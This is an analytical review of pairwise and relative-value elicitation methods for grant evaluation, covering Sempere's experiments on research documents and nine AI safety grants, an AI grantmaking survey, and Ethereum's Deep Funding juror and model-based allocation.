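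The essay *my cost effectiveness unit*, which proposes a single unit for comparing donations, similarly argues that most people are bad at putting numbers on such comparisons, so their errors affect their conclusions more than real differences between the opportunities do. It recommends putting numbers on everything for a while, debating them with others and resolving the big inconsistencies, but it doesn't show that people who do this become more accurate. In a March 2026 comment on the essay, a reader cited Sempere's survey as a reason for people to compare notes, and could not decide between a range as wide as Leech's and one as narrow as Moorhouse's.

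Leech, at least, had reasons for his wide range. He was the commenter who split a gap of 11 orders of magnitude into readership, importance and novelty. Errors in those factors would not change the answer much. If the 90% interval for each factor extends tenfold in both directions and the errors are independent, the interval for the product extends about 54-fold in both directions, which is less than two of the 11 orders of magnitude.

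Leech's argument is weaker where it assumes that value is proportional to all three factors. In 2020, Sempere tried something similar, scoring Gooen's posts from 0 to 4 on qualities such as scale, neglectedness and novelty. He treated the scores as logarithms and planned to multiply the underlying quantities, but the results didn't match his intuitions. He got a better match by cubing the sum of the scores, so that doubling a post's total score multiplied its value by 8. This shows that the choice of formula can matter more than the numbers that go into it, though it doesn't refute Leech, because Sempere's intuitions could have been too narrow.

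#### Confusion about "value"

Some participants were unsure what "value" meant. Sempere describes the answers as relative counterfactual values, but he wrote that if he repeated the experiment, he would make sure everyone used the same definition, whether counterfactual, Shapley or total value. He also considered asking about quality, value and counterfactuals separately.

This confusion could easily have changed some ratios tenfold or more. Suppose Shannon's paper brought information theory forward by five years, and the theory's benefits last for a century. The paper's counterfactual value is then about 5% of its total value. For a forum comment that nobody else would have written, the two values are the same. So a researcher thinking of total value would give a paper-to-comment ratio 20 times as large as a researcher thinking of counterfactual value would.

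A 20-fold difference is still tiny compared with the 30 million-fold difference between Leech's range and Moorhouse's. An unclear definition also doesn't explain why one person's answers conflict, unless that person switched meanings partway through.

#### Facts that few evaluators know

Zhang's main criticism of the survey was that he had very little intuition for the counterfactual impact of research he hadn't thought about deeply. He believes that a few works account for most of the impact, and that a work's impact depends on whether it caused specific things to happen. For example, a report may have led one funder to a good or bad decision, or a blog post may have drawn particular people into EA. For Shannon's paper, Zhang wondered whether having information theory earlier had made more dangerous approaches to AI more or less likely. He conceded that this criticism might just be an excuse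 for his poor orderings.

Gooen's posts illustrate Zhang's point. Two of them, *Graphical Assumption Modeling* and *Creating a Text Shorthand for Uncertainty*, received few upvotes and not very informative comments. They outlined what later became Guesstimate, a tool for calculating with uncertain numbers. In 2020, Sempere estimated that Guesstimate was worth more than everything else on Gooen's list combined. He based this on a guess at the average value of the more than 17,000 models people had built with it. A reader who didn't know about Guesstimate would have rated the two posts far too low, however carefully they compared them with other work. Sempere acknowledges that he noticed this example because the project succeeded.

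If Zhang is right, authors may be the best judges of their own work, because they know what came of it. His high rating for his own post could reflect knowledge rather than bias. His low rating for his other piece is some evidence against simple favouritism, but two documents are too few to tell. The other researchers could have asked him what the highly rated post had led to.

Leech proposed a discussion of this kind for all the largest disagreements, followed by a second round of estimates, because one person can't easily think of all the relevant facts. Sempere planned something similar, but participants would first make their own answers more consistent. He used a group discussion in his later experiment on the nine grants.

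Discussion can also make the estimates worse. Leech noted that it works less well if some participants are more persuasive, more easily led or higher in status than others. Another commenter pointed to research suggesting that evaluators who share information sometimes give more weight to each other's criticisms than praise, which leads to more conservative funding. Leech suggested using the estimates from before the discussion to allocate part of the money. A funder could also treat a large change between the two rounds as a sign that the first estimates were fragile.

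## The experiment on nine Open Philanthropy grants

In the March survey, the researchers worked alone. For his next experiment, Sempere added an hour of group discussion and a second way of collecting each person's values, and he replaced the research documents with nine AI safety grants that Open Philanthropy had made in 2018. Six evaluators valued the grants separately, then again after the discussion. He published the results in September 2022.

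He recruited friends and colleagues whose judgment he trusted and who knew something about AI safety. They also had to be fairly familiar with Open Philanthropy's grants, because otherwise the background research would have taken too long. Leech, Yagudin, Gooen and Sevilla had all taken part in Sempere's March survey. The two newcomers were Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, and an anonymous participant.

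Recruiting this way produces informed answers quickly, but, as in March, people from one small field may share some mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. Sempere also thanks Gooen for encouraging this line of research, so at least one evaluator was already interested in relative values.

### What the evaluators did

| Stage | Time per evaluator |
|---|---|
| Reading about the grants and the definition of value | 10 to 30 minutes |
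| First estimates, with the app and with the tree | 20 to 40 minutes |
| Best guess after seeing both sets of results | 5 to 30 minutes |
| Group discussion | 1 hour |
| Final estimates | 5 to 30 minutes |

These times add up to between 1 hour 40 minutes and 3 hours 10 minutes, which fits Sempere's summary of two to three hours per evaluator. Each evaluator had at most a little over three minutes to read about each grant.

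The first estimates were also quick. One evaluator's public file in *feat* has 20 comparisons from the app, and the tree needed nine more judgments. These 29 judgments took between 41 and 83 seconds each on average, including the time to type a reason for each comparison, so the reasons are brief. The evaluator's only reason for preferring Ought to Berkeley was "At least Ought is trying", and the reason for preferring it to Stanford was almost the same. The evaluator preferred AI Impacts to Ought partly because its work had been more useful for the evaluator's own research.

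One of the reasons shows how an evaluator working this fast can miss a factual error. The evaluator thought the Wilson Center no longer ran its AI policy seminars and took this, with a question mark, as a sign that they had not been a great success. But Open Philanthropy had renewed the 2018 grant with $368,440 over two years, because it still believed the seminars could inform policy, and it later gave more. The renewal is evidence against the evaluator's inference, and a few minutes of checking would have found it. It doesn't prove that the seminars worked, though, and they might have been between series in 2022.

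#### The briefing

To save time, Sempere gave the evaluators a briefing that summarised the nine grants. Some complained that it contained his opinions, and said they had followed the links to the original sources and paid little attention to the rest. Others found the opinions useful. He concedes that the briefing may have caused anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first figure or opinion one encounters.

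Sempere wasn't very worried about this anchoring. He argued that it may not matter if the result is accurate, just as few people mind when forecasters anchor on a base rate (how often similar events have happened before). Eli Lifland, who had commented on a draft, disagreed. He would want forecasters to find their own base rate rather than use one he gave them. He also pointed out that Sempere would naturally think the anchor was accurate, since it came from his own opinions.

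Lifland has the better argument. Anyone can check a base rate against the record, but the briefing's opinions covered questions the evaluators were supposed to judge for themselves. Anchoring also makes agreement harder to interpret, because six people who have read the same opinion may agree without having reached their views independently.

Sempere would stick more closely to facts and sources if he ran the experiment again. He also suggests giving evaluators a mostly factual document first and strongly encouraging them to make their own estimates. They could then read his opinions separately and adjust their estimates.

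### One person, two methods, different answers

Each evaluator was supposed to value the grants once with the app and once with the tree. Sempere also asked some of them how much one year of Paul Christiano's work, the tree's reference item, reduces existential risk, and one answered 0.03%.

Five evaluators completed both methods, so there are 45 cases in which the same person gave the same grant two 90% intervals. In 19 of them the intervals did not overlap, as would happen if someone valued a grant at 10 to 100 with one method and 500 to 1,000 with the other. The five evaluators had 6, 2, 5, 5 and 1 of these cases.

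| Grant | Evaluators, out of five, whose intervals did not overlap |
|---|---|
| Stanford | 4 |
| Ought | 3 |
| Oxford | 2 |
| Scholarships | 2 |
| MIRI | 2 |
| AI Impacts | 2 |
| Wilson Center | 2 |
| Fellowship | 1 |
| Berkeley | 1 |

The two estimates overlapped for 26 of the 45 pairs, so Sempere's heading that they "did not tend to overlap" is too strong. But 19 misses are still far more than good intervals would produce. If the two estimates have independent errors and equally wide intervals, and the evaluator isn't overconfident, the intervals miss each other only when their centres are more than 3.29 standard deviations apart. That happens 2% of the time, or for about one pair in 45. With intervals of very different widths, the rate could approach 10%, or four to five pairs. The expected number should be lower still, because the same person made both estimates with the same information.

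The intervals were therefore much too narrow. Under the same assumptions, they would have to be about 2.9 times as wide on a logarithmic scale to reduce the failures to 2%. For example, an evaluator who wrote "1 to 10" should have written about "0.1 to 90".

Some of the failures probably have a common cause. For example, one mistake about a reference grant in the tree could separate the intervals for its whole group. Some may also be harmless. Stanford, which failed most often, came last in the public file, and it makes no practical difference whether a grant is worth a thousandth or a ten-thousandth as much as the best one. Without Stanford, there are still 15 failures in 40 cases, a high rate for a method meant to guide funding.

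### Most of the value in one grant

After showing the evaluators their two sets of results, Sempere asked them for a best guess on each grant and rescaled the answers to sum to 100. Evaluator 4 gave the Oxford grant 71 and the scholarships 21.2, which left 7.8 for the other seven grants combined. Evaluator 4 therefore valued the Oxford grant at 3.3 times the scholarships and about 64 times the average of the other seven.

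Many evaluators put most of the expected value in a single grant. Sempere compares the pattern to a power law or the 80/20 rule, under which 20% of the items account for 80% of the value, though he found it a bit flatter. Evaluator 4's distribution was steeper than the 80/20 rule, with 92% of the value in two of the nine grants.

The results in the public file are similar. The next table shows that evaluator's values as shares of 100, calculated first with Sempere's program and then with logarithmic least squares on the medians of the same 20 comparisons.

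| Grant | Share from the program's means | Share from least squares |
|---|---|---|
| Oxford | 33.2 | 74.7 |
| Scholarships | 62.7 | 11.7 |
| Fellowship | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| AI Impacts | 0.4 | 2.6 |
| MIRI, Ought, Wilson Center, Berkeley and Stanford together | 0.005 | 0.4 |

The two calculations rank different grants first, and the first calculation comes from the version of the program that counted too many paths. But both give the bottom five grants a combined score of less than half a point. By Sempere's figures, those five received about $2.3 million of the roughly $4.14 million Open Philanthropy spent on the nine, so by this evaluator's estimates more than half of the money achieved almost nothing. The Oxford grant received about 10% of the total.

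Other evaluators had a similar tail of grants, and Sempere reports that some of these were widely seen as close to worthless. The evaluators were judging the results and how much difference the money made, so a grant in the tail could still have been a reasonable bet in 2018, or could have paid for good work that would have happened anyway.

The evaluators disagreed about whether grants could have done harm. In the final round, evaluator 3 gave the Oxford grant a range of −16 to 54. Treated as a normal distribution, this range implies about a 19% chance that the grant was harmful. The other five evaluators gave it ranges entirely above zero. Some of them may have ruled out harm, but the notation could also have hidden a small chance of it, because a range with two positive ends becomes a lognormal distribution, which has no negative values.

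### Whether the discussion brought agreement

The discussion took place about a month after the first estimates. Sempere admits that he put it off, partly because those estimates were so inconsistent, and says he would leave a shorter gap next time. The group went through the nine grants one by one in an hour, an average of less than seven minutes each, and people explained their views where they disagreed.

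He then asked everyone to divide about 100 units of value among the grants. Some found this more convenient and less painful than comparing pairs. He says the resulting estimates mostly agree, and gives the Oxford grant as his example. The middle values in this table are geometric means, except for evaluator 3's, which is an ordinary average because the range includes negative numbers.

| Evaluator | Final range for the Oxford grant | Middle of the range |
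|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 to 1,000 | 10 |
| 2 | 48 to 90 | 66 |
| 3 | −16 to 54 | 19 |
| 4 | 41 to 124 | 71 |
| 5 | 23 to 233 | 73 |
| 6 | 20 to 180 | 60 |

All six ranges overlap, but only between 48 and 54. If evaluator 3's upper bound had been 47 instead of 54, that range would not have overlapped with evaluator 2's. Evaluator 1's range covers four orders of magnitude and would overlap with almost any answer, so it is hardly evidence of agreement. Evaluator 1's first two methods had also conflicted most often, and the very wide range may honestly reflect that. Evaluator 5 gave an 80% interval, which would be about 17 to 324 as a 90% interval if the distribution is lognormal.

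Evaluators can pass the overlap test by giving wide ranges and fail it by giving narrow ones, so the middles of the ranges are more informative. They are only a rough guide, though, because not all of the distributions were lognormal. Four of the six middles lie between 60 and 73, which is close agreement for such a difficult question. The other two are 10 and 19. Evaluator 3's median for the fellowship was 35, so this person may well have thought the fellowship was the better grant.

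Dividing 100 units also makes disagreement about minor grants look small. If two evaluators both give the best grant 70 units, but one thinks a minor grant is worth a hundredth as much and the other thinks it is worth a thousandth, they will give the minor grant 0.7 and 0.07 units. These answers are less than one unit apart, even though the evaluators disagree by a factor of ten.

#### What else changed between the rounds

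The switch from means to medians could have changed the figures a lot even where nobody had changed their mind. A lognormal range of 20 to 180 has a mean of 75 and a median of 60. A range of 0.1 to 1,000 has a mean of about 500 and a median of 10.

Only four of the six evaluators went through every stage. Evaluator 6 used only the app in the first stage and is missing from the table of first best guesses. Evaluator 2 read the notes from the discussion but did not attend it. Some of the other four gave medians or 80% intervals where Sempere had asked for 90% intervals.

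Because so many things changed at once, the experiment can't show how much of the convergence came from the discussion. Having the same people divide 100 units both before and after they talked would have been a fairer test. Even then, some might have revised their answers just because they were thinking about the grants a second time. Asking a few evaluators to revise their estimates without discussion would have helped separate the two effects.

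#### Errors in the final table

A reader noticed two errors in the fellowship's row, and both probably have simple causes. When several 90% intervals are mixed equally, the combined interval can't extend below the lowest of them, so the fellowship's combined lower end of −73 was probably a mistake in the data or the calculation.

Evaluator 3's range of "250 to 320" doesn't contain its median of 35, possibly because nobody rescaled the range along with the other numbers. Dividing it by about eight gives 31 to 40, which does contain the median. An analyst who used the middle of the printed range instead of the median would raise the fellowship's average across the six evaluators by about 41 points, perhaps enough to put it first.

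We can't infer much about the evaluators' judgment from either error. But both remained in the published results of a small experiment with nine grants and six people, and a funder making hundreds of such estimates would need automatic checks. A simple check would be to reject any range that doesn't contain its median.

#### How far agreement is evidence

Sempere considers the convergence a weak but positive sign of accuracy. The evaluators may have rationally come to agree because they acquired the same knowledge, but social pressure or groupthink could also explain the convergence. He adds that deferring to others can improve estimates if the group correctly identifies who knows most about each grant.

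Sempere also appeals to Aumann's agreement theorem, which is roughly that two rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's current opinions can't knowingly continue to disagree. Lasting disagreement is therefore a sign that something has gone wrong. The theorem doesn't show that agreement is a sign of success, because people can also agree when a confident speaker wears the others down. As a test, Sempere proposes having a separate group, or one person with known good judgment, estimate the same values independently, and then comparing the results.

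### What the participants thought of it

One participant came away sceptical of pairwise comparisons. They had been very surprised by their own combined estimates, and believed others were surprised by theirs. They attributed the later convergence to common sense, and thought it came mostly from people moving points between grants rather than from the pairwise stage.

The final figures came from a conversation and a division of points. The pairwise comparisons may have helped the evaluators think about the grants beforehand, but the experiment had no group that skipped them. The evaluators might therefore have reached much the same final estimates in less time without the app or the tree.

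Gooen was harsher about the results but more optimistic about relative evaluations, though he expected them to need many clever innovations. He called the results clearly mediocre because the estimates were "all over the place" and wildly inconsistent. The inconsistency suggested to him that eliciting these values well is very difficult, but also that there is a lot of room to improve. He saw the experiment as a first version built to find out what fails, an approach he generally prefers to spending a long time trying to get everything right at once.

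He thought most of the group were estimating the relative value of such projects for the first time, with very little earlier work to draw on, and he considered all the numbers questionable, including his own. He disagreed with the other evaluators mainly because he thought some of their ranges were much too narrow. Sempere agreed that the estimates were generally too narrow, with many covering only one order of magnitude. The confusion about whether to estimate a grant's actual or expected value could explain some of the narrowness.

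Gooen suggested two large changes to the exercise. The first was to gather much more information. If a programme funds ten people, evaluators should ideally have a table of everything those people produced, with comments from others in the field. He believes that much of evaluation depends on good systems for collecting such information. For the 2018 fellowship, this would mean listing the seven fellows' papers and what other researchers thought of them, which is much more than an evaluator can find in three minutes.

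His second suggestion was to ask people to predict how valuable a council would think a grant was. He believed they had instead answered "how valuable do you think this is?" He expected the predictions to be much more uncertain, and possibly much more important to readers. They could also be checked if the council later met, though an accurate prediction would still repeat any mistakes the council made.

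### The cost, and whether to do this for every grant

Sempere estimated that the experiment took 20 to 40 hours of people's time in total. He based this on the following inputs:

| Task | Hours |
|---|---|
| Evaluators' work | 2 to 5 each, for 5 to 6 people |
| Preparation | 2 to 4 |
| Hosting the discussion | 2 |
| Reminding people | 0.3 to 2 |
| Writing up the results | 4 to 15 |
| Paying the participants | 0.2 to 0.5 |

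His model gives 2.6 to 4.9 hours per grant, or about 23 to 44 hours for all nine. On average, the evaluators account for about 18 hours and the organiser for 14 or 15, including about eight for the write-up.

Sempere thought that further work on the method might reduce the time needed to one hour per grant. The evaluators alone spent about two hours on each grant between them, so a shorter write-up wouldn't be enough. The funder would also have to use fewer evaluators or give each one less time, and the evaluators were already short of time.

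Sempere then asked what it would take to evaluate every grant in effective altruism. Open Philanthropy had made 216 grants in 2021 and the Long-Term Future Fund had made 46. The FTX Future Fund, a new funder, had made 113 so far in 2022. These add up to 375, and he guessed that the true annual total was between 300 and 1,000. At the experiment's rate, evaluating that many would take the equivalent of half to two full-time people, which was less than he had expected.

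One full-time employee couldn't do the job, even though the total sounds modest, because it requires five or six evaluators. With about 550 grants a year, each would have to spend roughly 200 hours, or five working weeks. They would also need to know the grants already, as the evaluators in the experiment did. Otherwise, they would need extra time for the research that Sempere avoided by recruiting such people. He acknowledges that dividing the work among many people also adds time for coordination and for switching between tasks.

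For large grants, the evaluators' time costs little compared with the grants themselves. At a hypothetical $100 an hour, 40 hours would cost $4,000, about a tenth of 1% of the money spent on the nine grants. For the $6,771 workshop that Sempere excluded, one grant's share of the work would cost $260 to $490, or 4% to 7% of the grant. A funder can therefore afford to spend far more time on its large grants than this experiment took, and it has little reason to accept rushed judgments about them.

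Lifland was more excited about evaluating whole organisations and research agendas in depth than about extending shallow estimates to every grant. The full programme of shallow estimates would take about 2,000 hours a year at Sempere's central estimate, which is enough time for 50 evaluations of 40 hours each. The results give some support to Lifland's preference, because if most of the value lies in one or two grants out of nine, it makes sense to spend most of the time on the likely candidates rather than three or four hours on each grant. But a funder first needs some way to pick the candidates. A quick round of relative estimates could do that, provided the funder leans towards keeping uncertain grants in.

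Sempere considers the procedures potentially useful for rapid evaluation, for getting from no evaluation to a rough one, and for identifying disagreements. For important decisions, he recommends spending more time on an explicit model of how a grant leads to its effects. He also mentions that relative estimates could help senior and junior grantmakers align their intuitions, but he doesn't think this is particularly likely to happen, perhaps because the people who could organise it have more valuable things to do.

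## Comparisons by larger groups and in real funding rounds

Sempere's two experiments had six evaluators each, and no funder awarded money based on their answers. *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* reports a blogger's online survey that put similar questions to a larger group. Readers with experience in AI alignment, and especially in AI grantmaking, said how much they valued goods such as a new AI journalist or a better US policy on AI. The blogger received 61 responses and disqualified 11, mostly for failing a comprehension question at the start. A similar check would have helped in Sempere's experiments, where some participants were unsure what "value" meant.

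The reference item was one extra technical researcher graduating from a programme like MATS, which trains people for alignment research. The blogger chose a person rather than a dollar because a dollar means different things to people who manage very different amounts of money. One of the goods was $1 million for a smart grantmaker who shared the respondent's values. At the median, respondents valued this at eight researchers, or $125,000 per researcher.

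Readers worked out other exchange rates from the medians and posted them as comments. Converted into researchers, they are:

| Good | Median value in researchers |
|---|---|
| Improving US AI policy by 5 percentage points | 65 |
| Improving a big AI company's safety orientation by 5 percentage points | 20 |
| One extraordinary policy person | 15 |
| $1 million for a good grantmaker | 8 |
| One technical AI academic | 5 |
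| One good video explainer | 2 |
| One typical AI journalist | 1.2 |
| One typical policy person | 0.7 |

Everybody compared each good with the same researcher, so the survey needed only one answer per good. As with Sempere's tree, the drawback is that respondents never gave a second answer that could contradict the first. The readers' conversions partly made up for this by showing what the answers implied, and one reader thought a couple of the implied rates sounded "super wrong".

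A rate implied by two medians may not match anyone's opinion, though. By the medians, the improvement in US policy is worth as much as 93 typical policy people. Suppose three respondents value the improvement at 20, 65 and 500 researchers, and a policy person at 0.1, 2 and 0.7. The medians are 65 and 0.7, which also imply a rate of 93. But the respondents' own rates are 200, 32.5 and 714, with a median of 200. An analyst who has the individual answers should calculate each person's rate first and then take the median.

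The blogger warned that the $125,000 figure came from a wide range of estimates and recommended using the results only as a very rough starting point. Weighting respondents by experience, or by how much the blogger trusted them, made little difference. Another reader analysed the answers and found that support for policy work, outreach and technical work formed three fairly clear clusters. The reader thought this suggested that the answers were meaningful, but not that the values were right.

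### The disputed value of US policy

One commenter called the results "extremely implausibly bearish on public policy". The US government can make binding rules for all the leading AI companies, yet respondents valued a 5-point improvement in its AI policy no more highly than 13 technical academics or about $8.1 million for a good grantmaker. Another replied that the best AI think tanks ask for grants of $2 million to $5 million and seem influential, so $8 million might buy such an improvement. A third person asked what made those think tanks influential.

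Another reply was that "5%" had no clear meaning. This commenter first read it as a 5% increase in the government's competence on AI risk, which would be easy to achieve because the current level is close to zero. But respondents to the survey in *Results of an informal survey on AI grantmaking* had to imagine that the range of possible US policies shifted from being centred on the 50th-percentile outcome, by their own standards, to being centred on the 55th.

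Even with that definition, the item's value depends on how much the possible policies differ. If the outcomes follow a bell curve, the move is about an eighth of a standard deviation. If one respondent thinks a standard deviation of policy changes the risk of catastrophe by 1 percentage point and another thinks it changes the risk by 10, their values for the item will differ tenfold even if they agree about everything else. The commenter who had complained about the wording saw little difference between policies within those percentiles, and still preferred the 32.5 video explainers that were equally valuable according to the medians.

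Other items were just as vague. A commenter from MATS thought the survey's description of an exceptional technical researcher could fit people whose impact differed by more than four orders of magnitude. It was also unclear whether "creating" a researcher included all the person's earlier training. A median for such a category isn't enough to value a particular grant, because the funder would still have to judge where in the category the grant falls.

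The same commenter pointed out that $100,000, the blogger's rounded figure for a researcher, was four to five times the actual cost of adding one person to a MATS cohort. There are two objections to using this as an argument for expanding MATS. The survey had asked about an average graduate, and someone argued that an extra place would go to a weaker one. Other organisations also bear some of the cost, since most participants have already spent dozens to hundreds of hours reading or taking part in the community. The commenter thought that an extra graduate would have to be worth less than 80% of an average one before the multiple dropped to three or four. This answers the first objection fairly well, but not the second.

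### Deep Funding

Deep Funding divides money among the open-source projects that support Ethereum, a blockchain. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, introduced the scheme. Evaluators, called jurors, see two software repositories, choose the one that is more valuable to Ethereum and say how many times as valuable it is. They can't compare thousands of projects this way, so people build AI models to propose weights for all of them, and the organisers reward those whose weights best match the jurors' answers.

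Entrants describe the scoring rule in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding*. If a juror says project i is worth r_ij times project j, and a model gives them weights w_i and w_j, the model's error is

e = ln(w_i / w_j) − ln r_ij.

The score is the Huber loss of that error, where lower is better:

- e²/2, if e lies between −δ and δ
- δ × (|e| − δ/2), if the error is larger

The threshold δ limits the effect of extreme answers. One entrant's code set it to 1. Suppose a model gives two projects weights of 0.04 and 0.01, a ratio of 4, and a juror says 10. The error is 0.92 in absolute value, and the loss is 0.42. If the juror says 999 instead, the error is 5.5 and the loss is 5.0. The formula for small errors would give a loss of 15.2.

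The same formula can turn the jurors' answers into a single scale. The extreme answer then influences the fitted weights only 1.1 times as much as the moderate one, rather than six times as much. A participant's notes on the scheme, *Deep Funding*, mention squared errors in logarithms as an alternative, which would make the method logarithmic least squares. According to the notes, the choice of formula greatly affects how much money projects receive.

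#### Size of the rounds

The first pilot had $170,000 for projects and $80,000 for prizes, according to *Deep Funding* by Gitcoin, which runs funding rounds for open-source software. Jurors in the trial run made roughly 650 to 700 comparisons among 45 repositories, and the winner of a contest with 30 entries supplied the weights that divided the funds.

The next round had $350,000 for 98 repositories and the software they depend on. The organisers' rules, set out in *Deep Funding GG24 Web3 Tooling and Infra Round*, give the example of a repository with a weight of 0.1, which earns $35,000. If jurors judge 80% of its value to be original, it keeps $28,000 and passes $7,000 to its dependencies.

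In this round a prediction market sets the weights. Traders who think a repository is undervalued can buy its share, and they profit if the jurors' answers later support them. The organisers had tested a market in the trial run with ten subsidised model builders, of whom five made a profit and three made a small loss. The organisers considered this good news, but a trader can profit by predicting the jurors' mistakes, so the profits don't show whether the jurors were right.

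#### How often jurors agreed

The clearest figures come from *deepfunding jury analysis* (2025), which covers 611 comparisons by 51 jurors between December 2024 and March 2025. Thirty jurors compared Ethereum's core projects, and 21 compared the more general software those projects use. The analysis measured agreement on pairs that exactly two jurors had judged.

| | Core projects | Dependencies |
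|---|---|---|
| Pairs with exactly two answers | 60 | 28 |
| Agreement on which project was worth more | 63% | 89% |
| 95% interval for the agreement rate | 51% to 74% | 73% to 96% |
| Median time per comparison | 2.8 minutes | 1.3 minutes |

Two jurors choosing at random would agree half the time, so agreement on the core projects was not much better than chance. If jurors answer independently, and each has the same chance on every pair of choosing the project most jurors would choose, that chance is about 76%, because 0.76² + 0.24² is about 0.63. A majority of five jurors would choose that project about 90% of the time. More jurors per pair would therefore make the order more stable, although it could still be wrong.

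The analysis concludes that 89% agreement is a basis for larger deployments. Allan Niemerg, who later took over collecting jurors' answers, was much less impressed with the comparisons of dependencies. In *Lessons from Building Verdict*, he writes that this part of the trial largely failed because the lists mixed important libraries with irrelevant tools. Comparing software that keeps the whole network in agreement with a package that formats code "felt absurd because it was absurd". As with Sempere's research documents, people agree easily when the items differ that much, so the 63% is a better guide for close funding decisions.

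Longer thinking did not visibly improve the answers. The designers had disagreed about whether jurors should spend a few seconds or several minutes on a pair. When two jurors had judged the same core projects, the slower one rarely gave a very different answer, and the differences looked random. For dependencies, slower jurors tended to give smaller factors. The suggestion in the analysis to encourage faster decisions goes beyond the evidence, because nobody knew the correct answers and the times are only the gaps between one juror's successive votes, which may include breaks.

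#### Whether jurors exaggerate

Niemerg argues that jurors overstated the differences between projects by a factor of about three. The median ratio they gave was 5, but when he fitted a single scale to everyone's comparisons, the median ratio between projects was 1.8.

Part of that gap would appear even if no juror exaggerated, because disagreements partly cancel out in the fitted ratios. If one juror says A is worth 5 times B and another says B is worth 5 times A, the fitted ratio is 1. Niemerg found that jurors disagreed about the order 40% of the time. If the real differences and the jurors' errors both follow bell curves on a logarithmic scale, that much disagreement would raise the median answer from 1.8 to about 2.9. Exaggeration probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap, from 2.9 to 5.

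This may help explain why chained ratios in QURI's experiments were far larger than the direct answers. The Deep Funding jurors mostly compared projects of similar value, so their answers are some evidence that people overstate the small ratios that make up a chain.

When models are scored on how closely they match jurors' judgments, any exaggeration in those judgments carries over to the models. One entrant in the $350,000 round scored the 98 repositories by hand, from about 28 to nearly 100, and converted the scores to weights proportional to exp(score/T). Lowering T widens the gaps between projects, and every reduction from T = 35 down to T = 4 improved the entrant's result. Over that range, a 100-point project's weight goes from about 8 times that of a 28-point project to about 66 million times. The entrant inferred that the jury had strong opinions about relative importance. This fairly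 describes the jurors' numbers, but the real differences between projects could be much smaller.

#### From answers to money

Two attempts to predict the same jurors gave their top projects shares that differed elevenfold. At T = 4, the entrant's model gave 37% of the weight to Solidity, Ethereum's main programming language, which would be $129,500 of the $350,000. At the time of the organisers' update, the leading repository in the prediction market had a weight of 3.3%, or $11,550. The market price was not strong evidence either, because model builders had traded only $1,500 and the market had started from the weights of an earlier contest's winning model.

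Jurors can't foresee such consequences when they answer one pair at a time. In the trial, one juror valued Solidity at 999 times Remix, a tool for writing Solidity programs. When Niemerg reconciled this with the other comparisons, Solidity received about 25% of all the funding. He asks whether the juror intended that result, and notes that the app gave them no way to find out. The participant's notes in *Deep Funding* mention another repository that got 30% in the pilot, a share that jurors did not consider reasonable. An app could show jurors the shares their answers imply and let them revise those answers, much as Sempere's evaluators did when they divided 100 units.

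The organisers have debated whether to drop the factor and ask only which project is more valuable. They kept it to avoid spreading the money too evenly, which would also reward projects for splitting into several repositories. If every repository got a similar amount, a project that split into three would triple its income.

The notes propose another way to avoid asking for factors. The organisers could fix the distribution of weights in advance and ask jurors and models only for the order. Under Zipf's law, the second project gets half as much as the first, the third gets a third as much, and so on. With 98 repositories and $350,000, first place would earn about $67,700 and last place about $690. Jurors may find this easier, but a formula would then determine how much better the first project is than the second, which is what ratio questions are meant to measure.

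#### Finding enough jurors

For the $350,000 round, Niemerg built a new app called Verdict, with project summaries and a button for skipping a comparison. Buterin shared the public launch in December 2025. After about three months, only some 20 jurors had finished the whole process. Most of the data came from people an organiser had contacted personally, and the best data came from sessions where the organiser met a project's maintainer in person or on a call. Niemerg concludes that motivation, rather than the interface, was the main constraint.

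The organisers counted about 200 comparisons among the round's 98 repositories. These covered at most about 4% of the 4,753 possible pairs, with an average of four comparisons per repository. Jurors also picked three favourites to include, so obscure repositories probably had fewer than four. The organisers defend the extra attention to top projects on the grounds that most of the money goes to them.

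Niemerg tried two ideas for choosing better questions, and both failed. Jurors disliked naming the least valuable repository because they had to scan a long list of projects they barely knew. They also found it harder to pick a project similar in value to a given one than to compare a random pair. A funder that wants close comparisons should therefore choose the pairs itself, based on jurors' earlier answers.

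Niemerg recommends that a project be eligible for money only if somebody associated with it completes the evaluation. This would bring in people who know the software well, but many of the judgments would then come from people competing for the same $350,000. The organisers could reduce the conflict by ignoring maintainers' answers about their own projects, although maintainers could still mark down close rivals.

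### Dividing a budget

Deep Funding pays projects in proportion to their estimated value. This is a reasonable way to divide a reward for finished work, but it can waste money on new grants, because the ratio of two projects' values doesn't measure how much more each could do with another dollar.

Suppose a funder has $100,000 for two applicants. The first thousand dollars given to applicant A is worth about 10 units of value, but each further thousand is worth steadily less, reaching zero at $40,000. Every thousand dollars given to applicant B is worth 2 units. If each received $50,000, A would produce 200 units and B 100, so an evaluator could correctly say that A is worth twice as much as B.

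Dividing the money two to one gives A $66,667, of which $26,667 achieves nothing, and produces about 267 units in total. The funder does better by giving each thousand dollars to whichever applicant would produce more value with it. A's next thousand is worth 10 − 0.25a units, where a is the amount it has already received in thousands of dollars. This equals B's 2 units when a is 32, so the best division is $32,000 for A and $68,000 for B, which produces 328 units.

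To find this division, the funder needs a curve for each applicant instead of a single ratio. An evaluator could draw each curve from a few relative values, such as "A's second $20,000 is worth a third as much as its first", which is true in this example. The evaluator also has to compare A's curve with B's in at least one place, so comparing unlike projects is still difficult.

### Language models as evaluators

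Language models can make far more comparisons than busy experts. For the $350,000 round, Niemerg used them to weight each repository's dependencies. A model first searched the code and cut the list from 13,099 repository-dependency pairs to 5,314, at a cost of $10 to $15. A model then compared random pairs of dependencies. It made about five times as many comparisons as there were dependencies, or roughly 26,600 over the whole round. Jurors and maintainers had submitted about 500 evaluations of all kinds.

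For each pair, Niemerg prompted the model to argue for one dependency, then for the other, before choosing one and giving a factor. The prompt listed considerations such as what would break without the dependency and how easily another could replace it, and suggested factors of 2 to 5 for similar dependencies and 1,000 to 10,000 for extreme cases. The spread of the resulting weights therefore comes partly from Niemerg's instructions rather than from the code.

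Maintainers saw these weights already filled in and corrected the ones they disagreed with, typically four to seven entries. This was much less work than comparing up to 70 dependencies from scratch. Several maintainers said the model had correctly identified the three to five most important dependencies in nearly every case. However, they had seen the model's answer before giving their own, so some of their agreement may be anchoring, as with Sempere's briefing. One entrant in *Model Submissions GG24 Deep Funding* concluded that the best strategy was to stay close to the seed weights, as one would expect if jurors rarely moved far from them.

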